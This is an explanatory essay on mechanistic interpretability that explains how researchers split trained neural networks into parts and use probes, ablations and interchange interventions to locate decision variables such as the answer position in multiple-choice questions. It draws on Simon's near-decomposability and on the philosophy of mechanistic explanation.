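# Splitting a trained neural network into parts to find where a decision variable is encoded

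## What is a decision variable, and when does a part encode it?

A decision variable is an intermediate quantity that a neural network computes and that its output depends on. For example, a language model answering a multiple-choice question may first compute which option is right and only then which letter to print. Locating such quantities is one of the tasks of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal workings of trained networks produce their behaviour. Researchers have to search for these quantities because no engineer put them there. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

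The usual approach is to split the network into parts and test which part encodes the decision variable. A part can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single neuron. It can also be a direction in the network's activation space or a component of its weights, which a wiring diagram would not show.

### One question on its way through a language model

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses very simple questions. One prompt reads "A box is brown. What color is a box?" and then lists four options: A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for brown. The model should continue with D. Since the prompt already states the color, the question tests only whether the model can handle the multiple-choice format.

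The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network's weights are numbers fixed by training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt, so a question about a box produces different activations from a question about a banana.

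Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This description goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Each block reads from the stream and adds its result to it. If x is the vector at some position, the attention block changes it to x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ, where each h is the output of one attention head at that position, and the MLP block then changes the new x to x + m(x). Because the blocks only add, an early contribution stays in the sum unless a later one cancels it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by another set of weights to give each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. For the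 box question, "D" should get the highest score.

Attention heads can carry information from one position in the text to another, whereas an MLP block works on a single position at a time and can use only what is already there. According to course notes from Bau Lab, a head updates the token at position i by converting the vector at each position up to and including i into a form it can write into the stream, weighting the result by the attention between that position and i, and adding it to the stream at i.

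That matters for the box question because the model has to produce the D at the end of the prompt, while the option list sits several tokens back. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examined Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. Each layer has roughly 135 million weights in its MLP block and 67 million in its attention block. Yet on the multiple-choice questions of the HellaSwag benchmark, the MLP blocks raised the scores of all four letters about equally, and the attention heads produced the difference in score between the right letter and the wrong ones. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads contributed noticeably to any answer letter.

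### From coin tosses to answer positions

The term "decision variable" has a stricter meaning in neuroscience. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, use it for the quantity that combines evidence, prior expectations and the value of each outcome. A separate decision rule interprets this quantity to produce a choice.

Their toy example has two coins in a bag, a fair one and a trick one weighted to land heads 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly to work out which one it is. Each head adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to a running total, and each tail adds log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. This total is the decision variable. If the acceptable error rate is 5% either way, the person stops tossing once the total passes log 19, about 2.94, in either direction. Starting from zero, 17 heads in a row would be enough to say "trick", and 14 tails in a row would be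 enough to say "fair".

Neuroscientists look for the same kind of total in the brain. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 neurons at once in monkeys judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity, dominated by a small group of cells, behaved like accumulating evidence on individual trials and predicted what the animal chose and how long it took to decide.

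The term has a looser meaning for artificial networks. In the box question, the decision variable is the position of the right answer, a whole number from one to four that need not build up over time or cross a threshold. As in neuroscience, the quantity is separate from the rule that turns it into an output. Here the quantity is "fourth option" and the rule is "print the label of that option".

Mueller and colleagues express the hypothesis that a real model works this way as a causal model, a small explicit algorithm with named variables that they propose as a summary of what the network computes. Its three variables are the text of the prompt, the position of the right answer, and the answer letter. The text determines the position, and the position determines which letter the algorithm retrieves from the list. In a rival causal model, the text could determine the letter directly. The two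 models are hard to tell apart on ordinary prompts because the fourth option is nearly always labeled D. If an experimenter relabels the options Q, Z, R and X, a right answer in the fourth position stays there, but its letter changes from D to X.

When Wiegreffe and colleagues ran prompts with those labels, Olmo's later layers first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though none of these was a label in the prompt. The layers switched to the correct label only at layer 29 of 32. This counts against the idea that the model simply copies the letter from the list. It is consistent with the model representing a position before it represents the right letter, but doesn't prove that it does.

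### Three things that "encoded here" can mean

Someone who writes that a certain layer encodes the answer position may be making a modest claim or a very strong one.

The modest claim is that an observer can read the variable from the part. The standard tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict the variable from the part's activations. For a yes-or-no variable, a linear probe computes σ(w·r + b), where r is the activation vector and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe learns the direction w and the offset b from labelled examples. High accuracy on new examples means the information is present and easy to extract.

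In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes of this family on two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using school science questions. At the line break after the last option, before the model had processed the word "Answer", a probe could identify the winning option from the middle layers. To test whether the probe was detecting the option's position or its letter, they shuffled the labels but kept the options in the same order, and did not retrain the probe. At the line break, it still identified the position correctly but not the letter. In the late layers, close to the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed.

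A probe cannot show that the network uses the information it detects. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations and can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. They recommend probing only to generate hypotheses.

A different claim is that changing the part changes the output. An experimenter can test this by removing the part's contribution (an ablation) or by replacing its value with the one it takes on another input (an interchange intervention). Wong and colleagues tried such a swap at the line break, restricted to the directions that their winner probe relied on, and it had little effect on the answer. The same kind of swap at the opening bracket just before the answer had a strong effect. So a variable can be readable at a position where changing it, at least along those directions, does almost nothing. The model may still use the early signal,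 since, as Wong and colleagues caution, an intervention can fail because it covers too few directions.

Showing that a part can change the output reveals little about what the part encodes, because an output can depend on a part for many reasons. Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced Olmo's entire vector at the final position, one layer at a time, with the vector from a version of the question that listed the right answer in a different place. Replacing it at layer 24 was enough to switch the model's answer, so information that determines the answer is present by then. But moving the right answer from first to second also changes its letter from A to B, so this result doesn't show whether the vector encodes the position or the letter. When they swapped vectors between prompts that kept the position the same but labeled the options with letters in one and numerals in the other, the replacement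 took effect at layer 29. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that layer 24 encodes the position and layer 29 encodes the corresponding symbol.

The strongest claim, which settles that ambiguity, is that the part plays the variable's role in a stated causal model, so that changing the part affects the network in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm. Suppose the base input is the box question, whose answer is D, and the source input is another question with the labels Q, Z, R and X, whose answer is the second option, Z. An experimenter copies one part's value from the source into the base. If the part plays the role of the position, the model should now print B, the label of the second option in the box question. If it plays the role of the letter, the model should print Z. Printing B would be informative because B is the right answer to neither prompt, and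 only a network that handles position separately from letter has an obvious way to produce it. Mueller and colleagues ran tests of this design and generally found strong evidence for the position-then-letter model.

This sense of "encoded" requires a written causal model, because without one there would be no reason to expect B rather than anything else. The verdict is also relative to that model, since a part passes or fails as the answer position of one particular algorithm, and the network may use concepts that no one has thought to propose. Neuroscience has a similar difficulty. Gold and Shadlen observe that many different quantities would produce identical choices if the threshold shifted to match, so it is hard to say what a recorded signal stands for without knowing how the brain represents the other elements of the decision.

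### Neurons, directions and superposition

Each of these claims is about some part of the network, which may be larger than a single neuron. Early researchers studied networks neuron by neuron and found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Training adjusts the weights only to improve the output, which doesn't require a separate neuron for each quantity. A quantity can also be a pattern across many neurons, each of which also belongs to other patterns.

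Superposition is a hypothesis about why the sharing is so extensive. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with some overlap between directions, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful.

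Attention heads are similarly mixed, and some representations may span several layers. The part that carries a decision variable is therefore often a subspace, a set of directions that need not line up with any neuron. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of how layers in language models pass information to one another, describes models whose layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, where later layers read them. One such subspace in GPT-2, an early language model, has three dimensions.

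### Where a variable is and how it gets there

Even when a part passes the strictest test, the result shows only which layer, token and directions encode the answer position. It doesn't show the mechanism, which is the set of operations the weights perform to compute that position from the text. The causal model of Mueller and colleagues represents this step as a lookup table, so even a perfect score would leave open how the network connected "brown" in the first sentence with "brown" in the fourth option. Different mechanisms could produce the same value in the same place. Some heads might match repeated words. Or the network might grade each option as it reaches it and compare the grades at the end, which would fit another finding by Wong and colleagues, that the line break after each option carries a readable signal of whether the model will choose that option.

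A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is meant to account for one behaviour. It comes closer to a mechanism because it traces a path from input to output, but researchers still have to work out separately what each part computes. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights produce them.

They also mention a small transformer that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Surprisingly, it had learned to use a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person might. The researchers understood this only in retrospect. Someone who had only located the sum among the transformer's activations would have found the right variable without learning how it was computed.

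## Why study the parts before the whole?

Researchers can study a network without examining its internals, by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs, but they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that exhaustive testing is often infeasible, which makes it hard to rule out a failure on an untested input.

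One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this mistake. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

Looking inside a neural network helps only if its inside is easier to describe than the full list of its inputs and outputs. This is true if the network consists of parts that pass little information to one another. Researchers can then study each part over far fewer cases, and the information passed between parts is a natural thing to look for.

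### Counting the cases

A function that reads 20 binary inputs and outputs a 0 or a 1 can be completely described by a table with one row for every combination of inputs, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. If the function consists of two parts that each read ten of the inputs and pass on a single bit, plus a third part that computes the output from those two bits, each part can have its own table. The first two tables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows each and the third has four. That makes 2 × 1,024 + 4 = 2,052 rows, about 511 times fewer than the single table.

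For example, the output might be 1 when both halves of the input contain an even number of ones. The bit from the first part then means "the first half has an even number of ones", and that short phrase can replace 1,024 rows. Nothing else about the first ten inputs can affect the output. If the position-then-letter model is right, the answer position has a similar role in the box question, and once the network has selected the fourth option, the color of the box would no longer affect its answer.

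How much this saves depends on how much the parts pass on. If each of the first two parts passes on k bits, the third part has 4ᵏ rows, and the total grows quickly:

| Bits passed on by each part | Rows in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,052 |
| 5 | 3,072 |
| 8 | 67,584 |
| 10 | 1,050,624 |

At ten bits, each part may simply be copying its inputs, and the description is slightly longer than the original table.

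The benefit of splitting also depends on where the researcher divides the network. Suppose the output is 1 when the last ten inputs repeat the first ten exactly. A part that reads the first ten inputs would have to pass on all of them, since any one could cause a mismatch, so splitting the input into halves doesn't reduce the number of rows. But a researcher could pair the first input with the eleventh, the second with the twelfth, and so on. Ten parts with four rows each would check the pairs, and nine more parts with four rows each would combine the results one at a time, for a total of 76 rows.

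Most functions have no good split of any kind. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 functions of 20 binary inputs, and for a given division of the inputs, at most 2 to the power of 2,052 of them fit the two-part pattern. So anyone who argues for studying the parts first has to give some reason to think that the systems researchers care about are among the few that do split well.

### Rooms, cubicles and a faulty safe

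The classic argument that such exceptions are common in nature comes from Herbert Simon, a social scientist who also worked on early AI. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagines a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles. The temperature at first varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

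Simon describes the building with a table whose entry rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. The entry is large if the two cubicles share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they don't touch. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large entries in square blocks along the table's diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than a small number ε. Simon calls a system with this structure nearly decomposable.

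In the short run, therefore, what happens in one room is almost independent of what happens in the others, and in the long run each room depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room, rather than one per cubicle, is enough to describe how the building behaves. A room's temperature, like the single bit in the counting example, summarizes all the detail that matters to the other rooms.

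Simon also shows how much such a structure can speed up a search. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which gives 100¹⁰ combinations. A burglar trying them at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty, so that each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one in about 500 attempts.

A safe with ten dials is easier to crack if each dial clicks at its correct setting, because the burglar can check one dial before getting the others right. In a network, the equivalent of a click is an intermediate value that researchers can read and change. Kästner and Crook are more optimistic about networks than about brains, partly because researchers know every weight in a network, can carry out any experiment they like on it, and can see all the consequences.

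Simon gives an evolutionary explanation for why nature contains so many nearly decomposable systems. He tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he has to put it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on. If they have a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted each time they add a part, Tempus will take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon argues that complex organisms likewise evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build on.

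This doesn't obviously carry over to neural networks. Training adjusts all of the weights together rather than assembling the network from finished units, so it has no equivalent of Hora's half-built watch, which stays intact when he puts it down. A network might still develop separate parts, but for reasons other than the one in the watchmaker parable.

Simon also wonders whether the world looks hierarchical partly because people fail to notice or understand the aspects of it that aren't. Interpretability research could have the same bias. Tidy mechanisms are easier to find and explain than tangled ones, so the mechanisms in the literature may be unusually tidy, and generalizing from them could be misleading.

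### What the argument takes for granted

Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) includes Simon's idea in an account of how biologists and psychologists discover mechanisms by using two strategies together. Decomposition divides an activity of the whole system into a few simpler functions. Localization assigns each function to a part of the system, which doesn't have to be in one place. Splitting the multiple-choice task into "find the position" and "print the letter" is a decomposition, and finding the layer that holds the position is a localization.

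Bechtel and Richardson stress that scientists who study a system's parts before the whole are assuming that the system has a small number of functions that interact very little. They often don't know at the outset whether this assumption is realistic. They find out by seeing how closely they can predict the system's behaviour with it.

Wrongly assuming that a system's parts are independent can make you greatly underestimate how much information a prediction needs, as an example that Bechtel and Richardson take from population genetics shows. Suppose a geneticist wants to predict how the genetic make-up of a population will change, and is tracking six genes that come in five variants each. If the population inherits the genes independently of one another, the geneticist only needs to know how common each variant is, which takes 24 numbers. If some variants tend to be inherited together, the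 geneticist has to track combinations of variants across all six genes, which takes 15,624 numbers.

Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for reverse engineering a neural network. Researchers first decompose the network into simpler components, then form hypotheses about what each component does, and finally test those hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise either the hypotheses or the way they split the network. Being able to revise the split is important because the obvious one, into neurons and attention heads, often produces parts that do several unrelated things. Some researchers now split the network's weights instead of its activations.

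Reverse engineering compiled software involves a similar search for the right units. Machine code refers to memory locations by number, and it makes little sense until an engineer works out what each location stores. A network's activations are like unlabeled memory, except that a single quantity may be a direction across thousands of neurons. If researchers describe the activations using the wrong directions, each number they look at will be a mixture of several variables. They need to find the right parts first because they can try to interpret a weight that connects two meaningful variables, but usually not one that connects two arbitrary mixtures.

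All these versions of the argument assume that the parts interact either weakly or simply. In Simon's building, the interactions are weak. In the counting example, they are strong, since flipping one bit can change the output, but simple, because there is only one bit from each part to track. A decision variable must strongly affect the output, or it wouldn't decide anything, so researchers need the interactions between parts to be simple.

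The architecture of a transformer doesn't guarantee that its parts interact only weakly. The layers share the residual stream, and in principle any layer could use any of the thousands of numbers that a large model keeps there at each token position. Simon found a similar problem in economics, where most industries interact with only a few others but household consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them. He had to loosen his definition of near-decomposability to allow for this.

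The few attention heads that Wiegreffe and colleagues found to be responsible for Olmo's answers, and the three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2, suggest that trained models use much less of the residual stream than they could. These results make the premise plausible for particular tasks in particular models, but don't establish it for networks in general.

### When the pieces are clear but the whole isn't

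Researchers who can explain every piece of a network may still be unable to explain the network as a whole. An engineer may know how a transistor controls a current, how to build a processor out of transistors, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it. This engineer understands the pieces at every level and how they connect, but still doesn't know what the trained network is doing.

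Combining explanations of the parts gets harder as the parts get smaller and more numerous. If ten thousand researchers each explained one small circuit in a network, someone would still have to put those explanations together, and that could be most of the work.

The usual reply is that researchers can choose which pieces to explain. Transistors are a poor unit for explaining a neural network or a spreadsheet program, but that doesn't mean every unit is. The function that checks whether ten inputs repeat looks impossible to explain when split into halves but simple when split into pairs. Engineers also build very complicated systems from pieces that combine into something intelligible.

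This reply is right, but it understates the difficulty. Software engineers make their systems intelligible by designing the interfaces between the parts, and even then it is debatable whether anyone understands the largest systems well enough to guarantee their behavior. Nobody designed the interfaces inside a trained network, so researchers have to discover them, and they may be less clean than the ones a person would have chosen.

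A good way to check an explanation of the parts is to build something from it. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues did this with part of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team had found neurons that respond to curves and wanted to know how the network computes this response. They traced the connections back from the curve neurons to the input, through a circuit of five layers and around 50,000 weights. Neurons near the input respond to simple striped patterns at particular angles. Later neurons combine these into lines and rough curves, which the curve neurons then combine.

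The team also tested a less interesting explanation, that the neurons respond to particular curved objects rather than to curves themselves. Using artificial images, they found that the neurons in one layer responded to a curve whatever its color and whether or not it was filled in. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, using only the team's account of how the circuit works. This network and the original responded very similarly to the same images.

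This is about the strongest evidence one can get for an explanation of a circuit, because if the explanation had left out an important interaction, the networks would probably have differed. But it comes from the early layers of an image classifier, where the relevant concepts are lines and curves. Writing by hand the weights that let a language model identify which of four answers is correct is much harder.

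### Systems that may have no suitable parts

A more radical objection is that some systems can't be divided in the right way. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some good explanations in systems neuroscience use neither. They conclude that philosophers must either stretch the idea of a mechanism to cover these cases or accept that some explanations in biology aren't mechanistic. In a follow-up chapter with the same title plus "2.0", they argue that localization and decomposition fail because of features found in most complex biological systems, such as parts that depend on their context and constraints that apply to the whole system.

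Bechtel and Richardson also describe integrated systems, in which the organization of the whole helps determine what each part does, so studying a part in isolation gives the wrong answer. Their example is cell metabolism, which biochemists in the early 20th century treated as a chain of reactions. The discovery of coenzymes, which adjust the breakdown of food to the work the cell is doing, showed that this picture was far too simple.

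The biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt disagreed with Simon's evolutionary story. They argued that even if a system starts out as separate units, the units can specialize and adapt to one another over time, which makes the system harder to divide. If so, neural networks should arguably be even harder to divide than organisms, because their parts have adapted to one another from the first step of training.

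*Getting over Atomism* (Burnston, 2021) is the most direct reply to Silberstein and Chemero. It criticizes "holist inferences", which conclude that nobody can decompose a system into functions because its parts interact and depend on context. The counting example shows why such inferences need care, since the division into parts is perfect even though the effect of the first part depends entirely on context. Changing the bit from the first part always changes the output when the second half of the input has an even number of ones, and never does when that number is odd.

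A part's effect can depend on context even when the network has been divided into the right parts. An experiment on one part may therefore give different results in different settings, so some researchers also test parts in combination.

Kästner and Crook respond to the objection that a neural network's functions are too spread out to assign to components. They agree that functions need not line up with neurons or layers. But they consider decomposability a matter of degree, and they expect better methods to let researchers usefully decompose more systems. They think researchers can find out how far a given network can be divided only by trying to divide it.

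This risks making the parts-first approach impossible to refute, since any failure could be taken to mean that researchers haven't found the right parts yet. One way around this is to ask how much error a particular split introduces. Bechtel and Richardson suggest estimating this by comparing the strength of interactions between parts with the strength of those within them, an idea they take from Wimsatt. If the best available split still predicts a network's behaviour badly after a serious search, that is at least some evidence that the network has no good split. Bechtel and Richardson add that scientists often learn more from a failed decomposition than from a successful one, because the failure leads them to influences they had overlooked.

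### Starting from the top instead

Some researchers would rather begin with the whole. In representation engineering, Zou and colleagues look directly for high-level concepts and processes inside trained models. They present this as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, by which they mean breaking a network down into circuits. Kästner and Crook use "mechanistic interpretability" more broadly and regard representation engineering as one form of it.

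Simon's own examples can be used to argue for starting with the whole. One thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature of his building, without first mapping the cubicles. Simon also notes that, for some purposes, astronomers can treat a star as if it had no parts, even though it is extremely complex inside. Similarly, a direction in activation space that reliably indicates whether a model is about to refuse a request could be useful to someone who doesn't know which circuits produce it. If those circuits turn out to be too tangled to understand, the high-level approach may be the only one that works.

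The main risk is that researchers look for the concepts they would have used themselves. Sharkey and colleagues give several examples of models that reach the same answers as people in different ways. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than people do, so they may recognize an elephant by its hide instead of its shape. One classifier identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them in the photos. Someone who searched that classifier only for a representation of fins and scales would have missed its use of fingers.

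The chemist Justus Liebig made the same mistake in 1842, when he proposed a complete account of how animals use food, based on the chemical make-up of what they eat and excrete. Food is chemically more complex than waste, so he assumed that animals only break substances down. Bechtel and Richardson point out that his account fitted all the data he used. It was wrong because animals also build complex substances, as the physiologist Claude Bernard later showed. Liebig couldn't have discovered this from the inputs and outputs alone.

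Researchers who work from the bottom up can observe the effect of damaging a part and still misunderstand what the part normally does. Bechtel and Richardson give an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory. A radio may hum after someone removes a resistor, but that doesn't mean the resistor's purpose was to suppress humming. They therefore think that researchers need both bottom-up and top-down approaches. Experiments on parts provide the data to test a high-level model, and the model helps researchers interpret the experiments.

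The search for a decision variable combines top-down and bottom-up work. Researchers propose a variable, such as "answer position", by thinking about the task as a whole, then find out which part of the network, if any, behaves as the proposal predicts. They therefore need some idea of the whole before they finish studying the parts, but a high-level explanation of the network remains a guess until they have tied it to parts they can manipulate.

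### One behaviour in full, or the whole network in outline

Simplifying a network also means choosing what to leave out. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, a blog post that borrows two terms from mathematics, distinguishes two ways to do this. One is to explain part of the network's computation fully and ignore the rest, and the other is to describe the whole computation roughly and ignore the details. The post compares the first to a chapter of a book, which gives every word of one portion and leaves the rest open, and the second to a summary, which gives some information about the whole book but not its exact wording.

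Let f be the function a network computes from inputs X to outputs Y. A researcher who takes the subset approach tries to explain f only on a subset X′ of the inputs, but to predict the output there exactly. A researcher who takes the quotient approach keeps all of X but treats certain outputs as equivalent, and tries to predict only which group the output will fall into. For instance, a rough model of a chatbot might predict that the chatbot will refuse a request, but not how it will word the refusal. The post presents this link between simplifying the mechanism and simplifying the function as an intuition that probably has exceptions.

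A typical subset explanation describes how GPT-2 small predicts the recipient's name when it continues a sentence about one person giving something to another. It covers a small part of the model in great detail, on a narrow type of sentence. A familiar quotient explanation is that image classifiers first detect edges and curves, then combine them into more complicated shapes and finally into objects. The detailed study of the curve circuit in InceptionV1 supports that claim, which shows how studying one part can test a rough account of the whole.

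The two kinds of simplification sometimes overlap. A reader of the post commented that a rough model of a network works only within a certain domain, so in practice it also applies to a subset of inputs. The position-then-letter model is simplified in both ways. It applies only to multiple-choice questions, and it is very coarse because it doesn't explain the step from the text to the answer position.

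Which approach should come first depends on the researcher's question. If it is about one well-defined behaviour, it makes sense to start with that behaviour. The researcher can generate as many test prompts as necessary, the causal model makes a definite prediction for each, and errors show up quickly. Examples include searching for the variable behind multiple-choice answers or, as long as it is clear what counts as a refusal, the variable behind refusals.

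A rough outline of the network's modules should come first when nobody knows which part deserves attention. For example, the post suggests that a module that reasons about human psychology may be more important to study than one that handles simple perception. With an outline, researchers could decide where to spend their time, and different teams could work on different modules without having to understand the others. But such outlines are hard to get. Most of the research covered in the post is on subsets of the network, and one explanation it offers is that this work is easier with current experimental methods.

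An outline also matters more when the concern is how a model will behave on unanticipated inputs. An explanation of a single behaviour can be correct in every detail and still explain nothing else the network does. Knowing exactly how Olmo picks a letter from a list wouldn't tell anyone how it answers the same question without the list.

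## How does swapping activations test a part?

In an interchange intervention, such as the swap in the box question, the experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the value of one part. The experimenter then runs the network on a base input, replaces that part's value with the recorded one, and lets the later computation continue as usual. If the part plays the variable's role, the network's output should match the causal model's output on the base input when the variable is set to its value on the source input.

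Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. To add 17 and 25, you add 7 and 5, write down the 2 and carry the 1, which gives 42. The source is 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the causal model takes its carry from the source, it answers 32. If some part of a language model holds the carry, copying that part's activations from the source should make the language model answer 32 too. Like the B in the box question, 32 isn't the right answer to either input.

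One match could still be a coincidence, so researchers repeat the experiment on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the outputs agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ [ N(bᵢ; P ← P(sᵢ)) = M(bᵢ; Z ← Z(sᵢ)) ]

Here n is the number of pairs, and bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source of pair i. N is the network's output on the base when part P takes its source value, and M is the causal model's output on the base when variable Z takes its source value. The square bracket is 1 if N and M are equal and 0 otherwise. For a language model, they usually count as equal if its highest-scoring token is the one the causal model predicts. Mueller and colleagues use only inputs that the model answers correctly without any swap, so their scores don't measure how the model makes mistakes.

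### Nurses, aspirin and negation

Two papers from 2020 brought this kind of experiment to language models. One of them, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, borrowed a problem from medical statistics. A drug may give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may then affect their health. Statisticians want to separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. The paper treated neurons and attention heads like the aspirin, as intermediate steps through which an input may affect the model's output.

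In one example, a language model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. With "man" instead of "nurse", the figures are 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much one neuron contributes to this change, researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes for "man". In a similar experiment on attention in GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

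This kind of result shows where information about gender affects the output, but it doesn't test an account of the steps in between. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) compared the effect of each swap with an algorithm's prediction, and called the swap an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts, 2021) developed the approach further. Mueller and colleagues cite this second paper as the source of the term "interchange intervention".

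In the 2020 experiment, Geiger and colleagues used BERT, an early transformer, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Anyone who is dancing is moving, so "dance" entails "move". Negation reverses the relation, so "not move" entails "not dance". Their algorithm works out the relation between the two words and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". They looked for the variable that represents the relation before any reversal.

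Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where BERT might hold the word relation, at three tokens in each of 12 layers. Probes could decode the relation at 34 of them. The researchers then chose the most promising place and swapped its vector between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps. If the two examples had the same word relation, the answer should have stayed the same, and otherwise it should have flipped.

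BERT followed this rule only within certain groups of examples, the largest of which had 98 members. This was not luck, because if the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would have been less than one hundred-millionth. But 98 examples are less than 4% of the dataset and involve only a small share of its words, so the experiment confirmed much less than the probes had suggested. BERT may use the relation elsewhere, or in only some of the numbers in each vector, and the experiment would have missed both.

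### Why copy the value from a real input?

To test only whether a part matters, an experimenter can use a simpler replacement. A zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, and a mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Some researchers add random noise instead. Others use an optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that reduces the model's performance least on average.

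All of these can give the part a value it would never have on a real input. The rest of the network then receives a value it never received in training, and its response may reveal little about how it normally works. For example, a layer might represent the first, second, third and fourth options with four different vectors. The average of those vectors may not represent any option. Mueller and colleagues cite several earlier studies in favor of using values from real inputs, because the part then takes only values it would actually have.

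Copying in a real value also allows a more specific prediction than erasing the value does. If an experimenter erases the carry from 17 + 25, it isn't clear what the model should answer, so any change in the output would show only that the part matters. If the part encodes the carry, copying in a carry of zero should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Swapping can still put the network in an unnatural state. The copied value comes from a real input, but the parts downstream receive a mixture of source and base values, so they may take values that no real input would produce.

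### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy network shows what the test can detect that a probe can't. Its inputs are three numbers, a, b and c. Hidden unit 1 holds the sum S = a + b, and hidden unit 2 holds c. Its two yes-or-no outputs are whether S exceeds c and whether c exceeds 3. Hidden unit 3 also holds S but has no outgoing weight, so it can't affect either output. The causal model does the same calculation, with S as a named variable.

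Let the base be (1, 1, 4), so that S is 2. The network answers "no, yes" because 2 doesn't exceed 4 and 4 exceeds 3. Let the source be (3, 2, 9), so that S is 5. The causal model combines the 5 from the source with the 4 from the base and predicts "yes, yes".

| Units swapped | S used for the output | c used for the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | no, yes |
| Unit 1 | 5 | 4 | yes, yes |
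| Unit 2 | 2 | 9 | no, yes |
| Units 1 and 2 | 5 | 9 | no, yes |
| Unit 3 | 2 | 4 | no, yes |

Only swapping unit 1 gives the predicted output. Swapping unit 3 does not change the output. Unit 3 equals S on every input, so a probe would decode S from it perfectly and could not be used to distinguish it from unit 1.

Swapping units 1 and 2 together also fails, even though the pair includes the unit that holds S. The swap also copies the source's value of c, and 5 doesn't exceed 9. A part can therefore fail the test because it contains too much, so enlarging it won't necessarily help.

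Zeroing unit 1 would have been misleading here. S would have dropped from 2 to 0, and since neither value exceeds 4, the output would have stayed the same and unit 1 would have looked irrelevant.

### Choosing the pairs

An IIA score depends heavily on which pairs the researcher tests. Suppose the base is still (1, 1, 4) but the source is (2, 0, 1). S is 2 in both, so the causal model predicts no change. Swapping unit 1 gives the predicted output, but so does swapping unit 3 or swapping nothing. If 90 out of 100 test pairs were like this, a method that had found nothing would score at least 0.9.

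*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), which introduces a faster way to search for variables, scores sensitive and invariant pairs separately. The source and base have different values of the variable in a sensitive pair and the same value in an invariant pair. The paper criticizes earlier work for mixing the two, because a method that changes nothing can get a perfect score on invariant pairs and so a high average.

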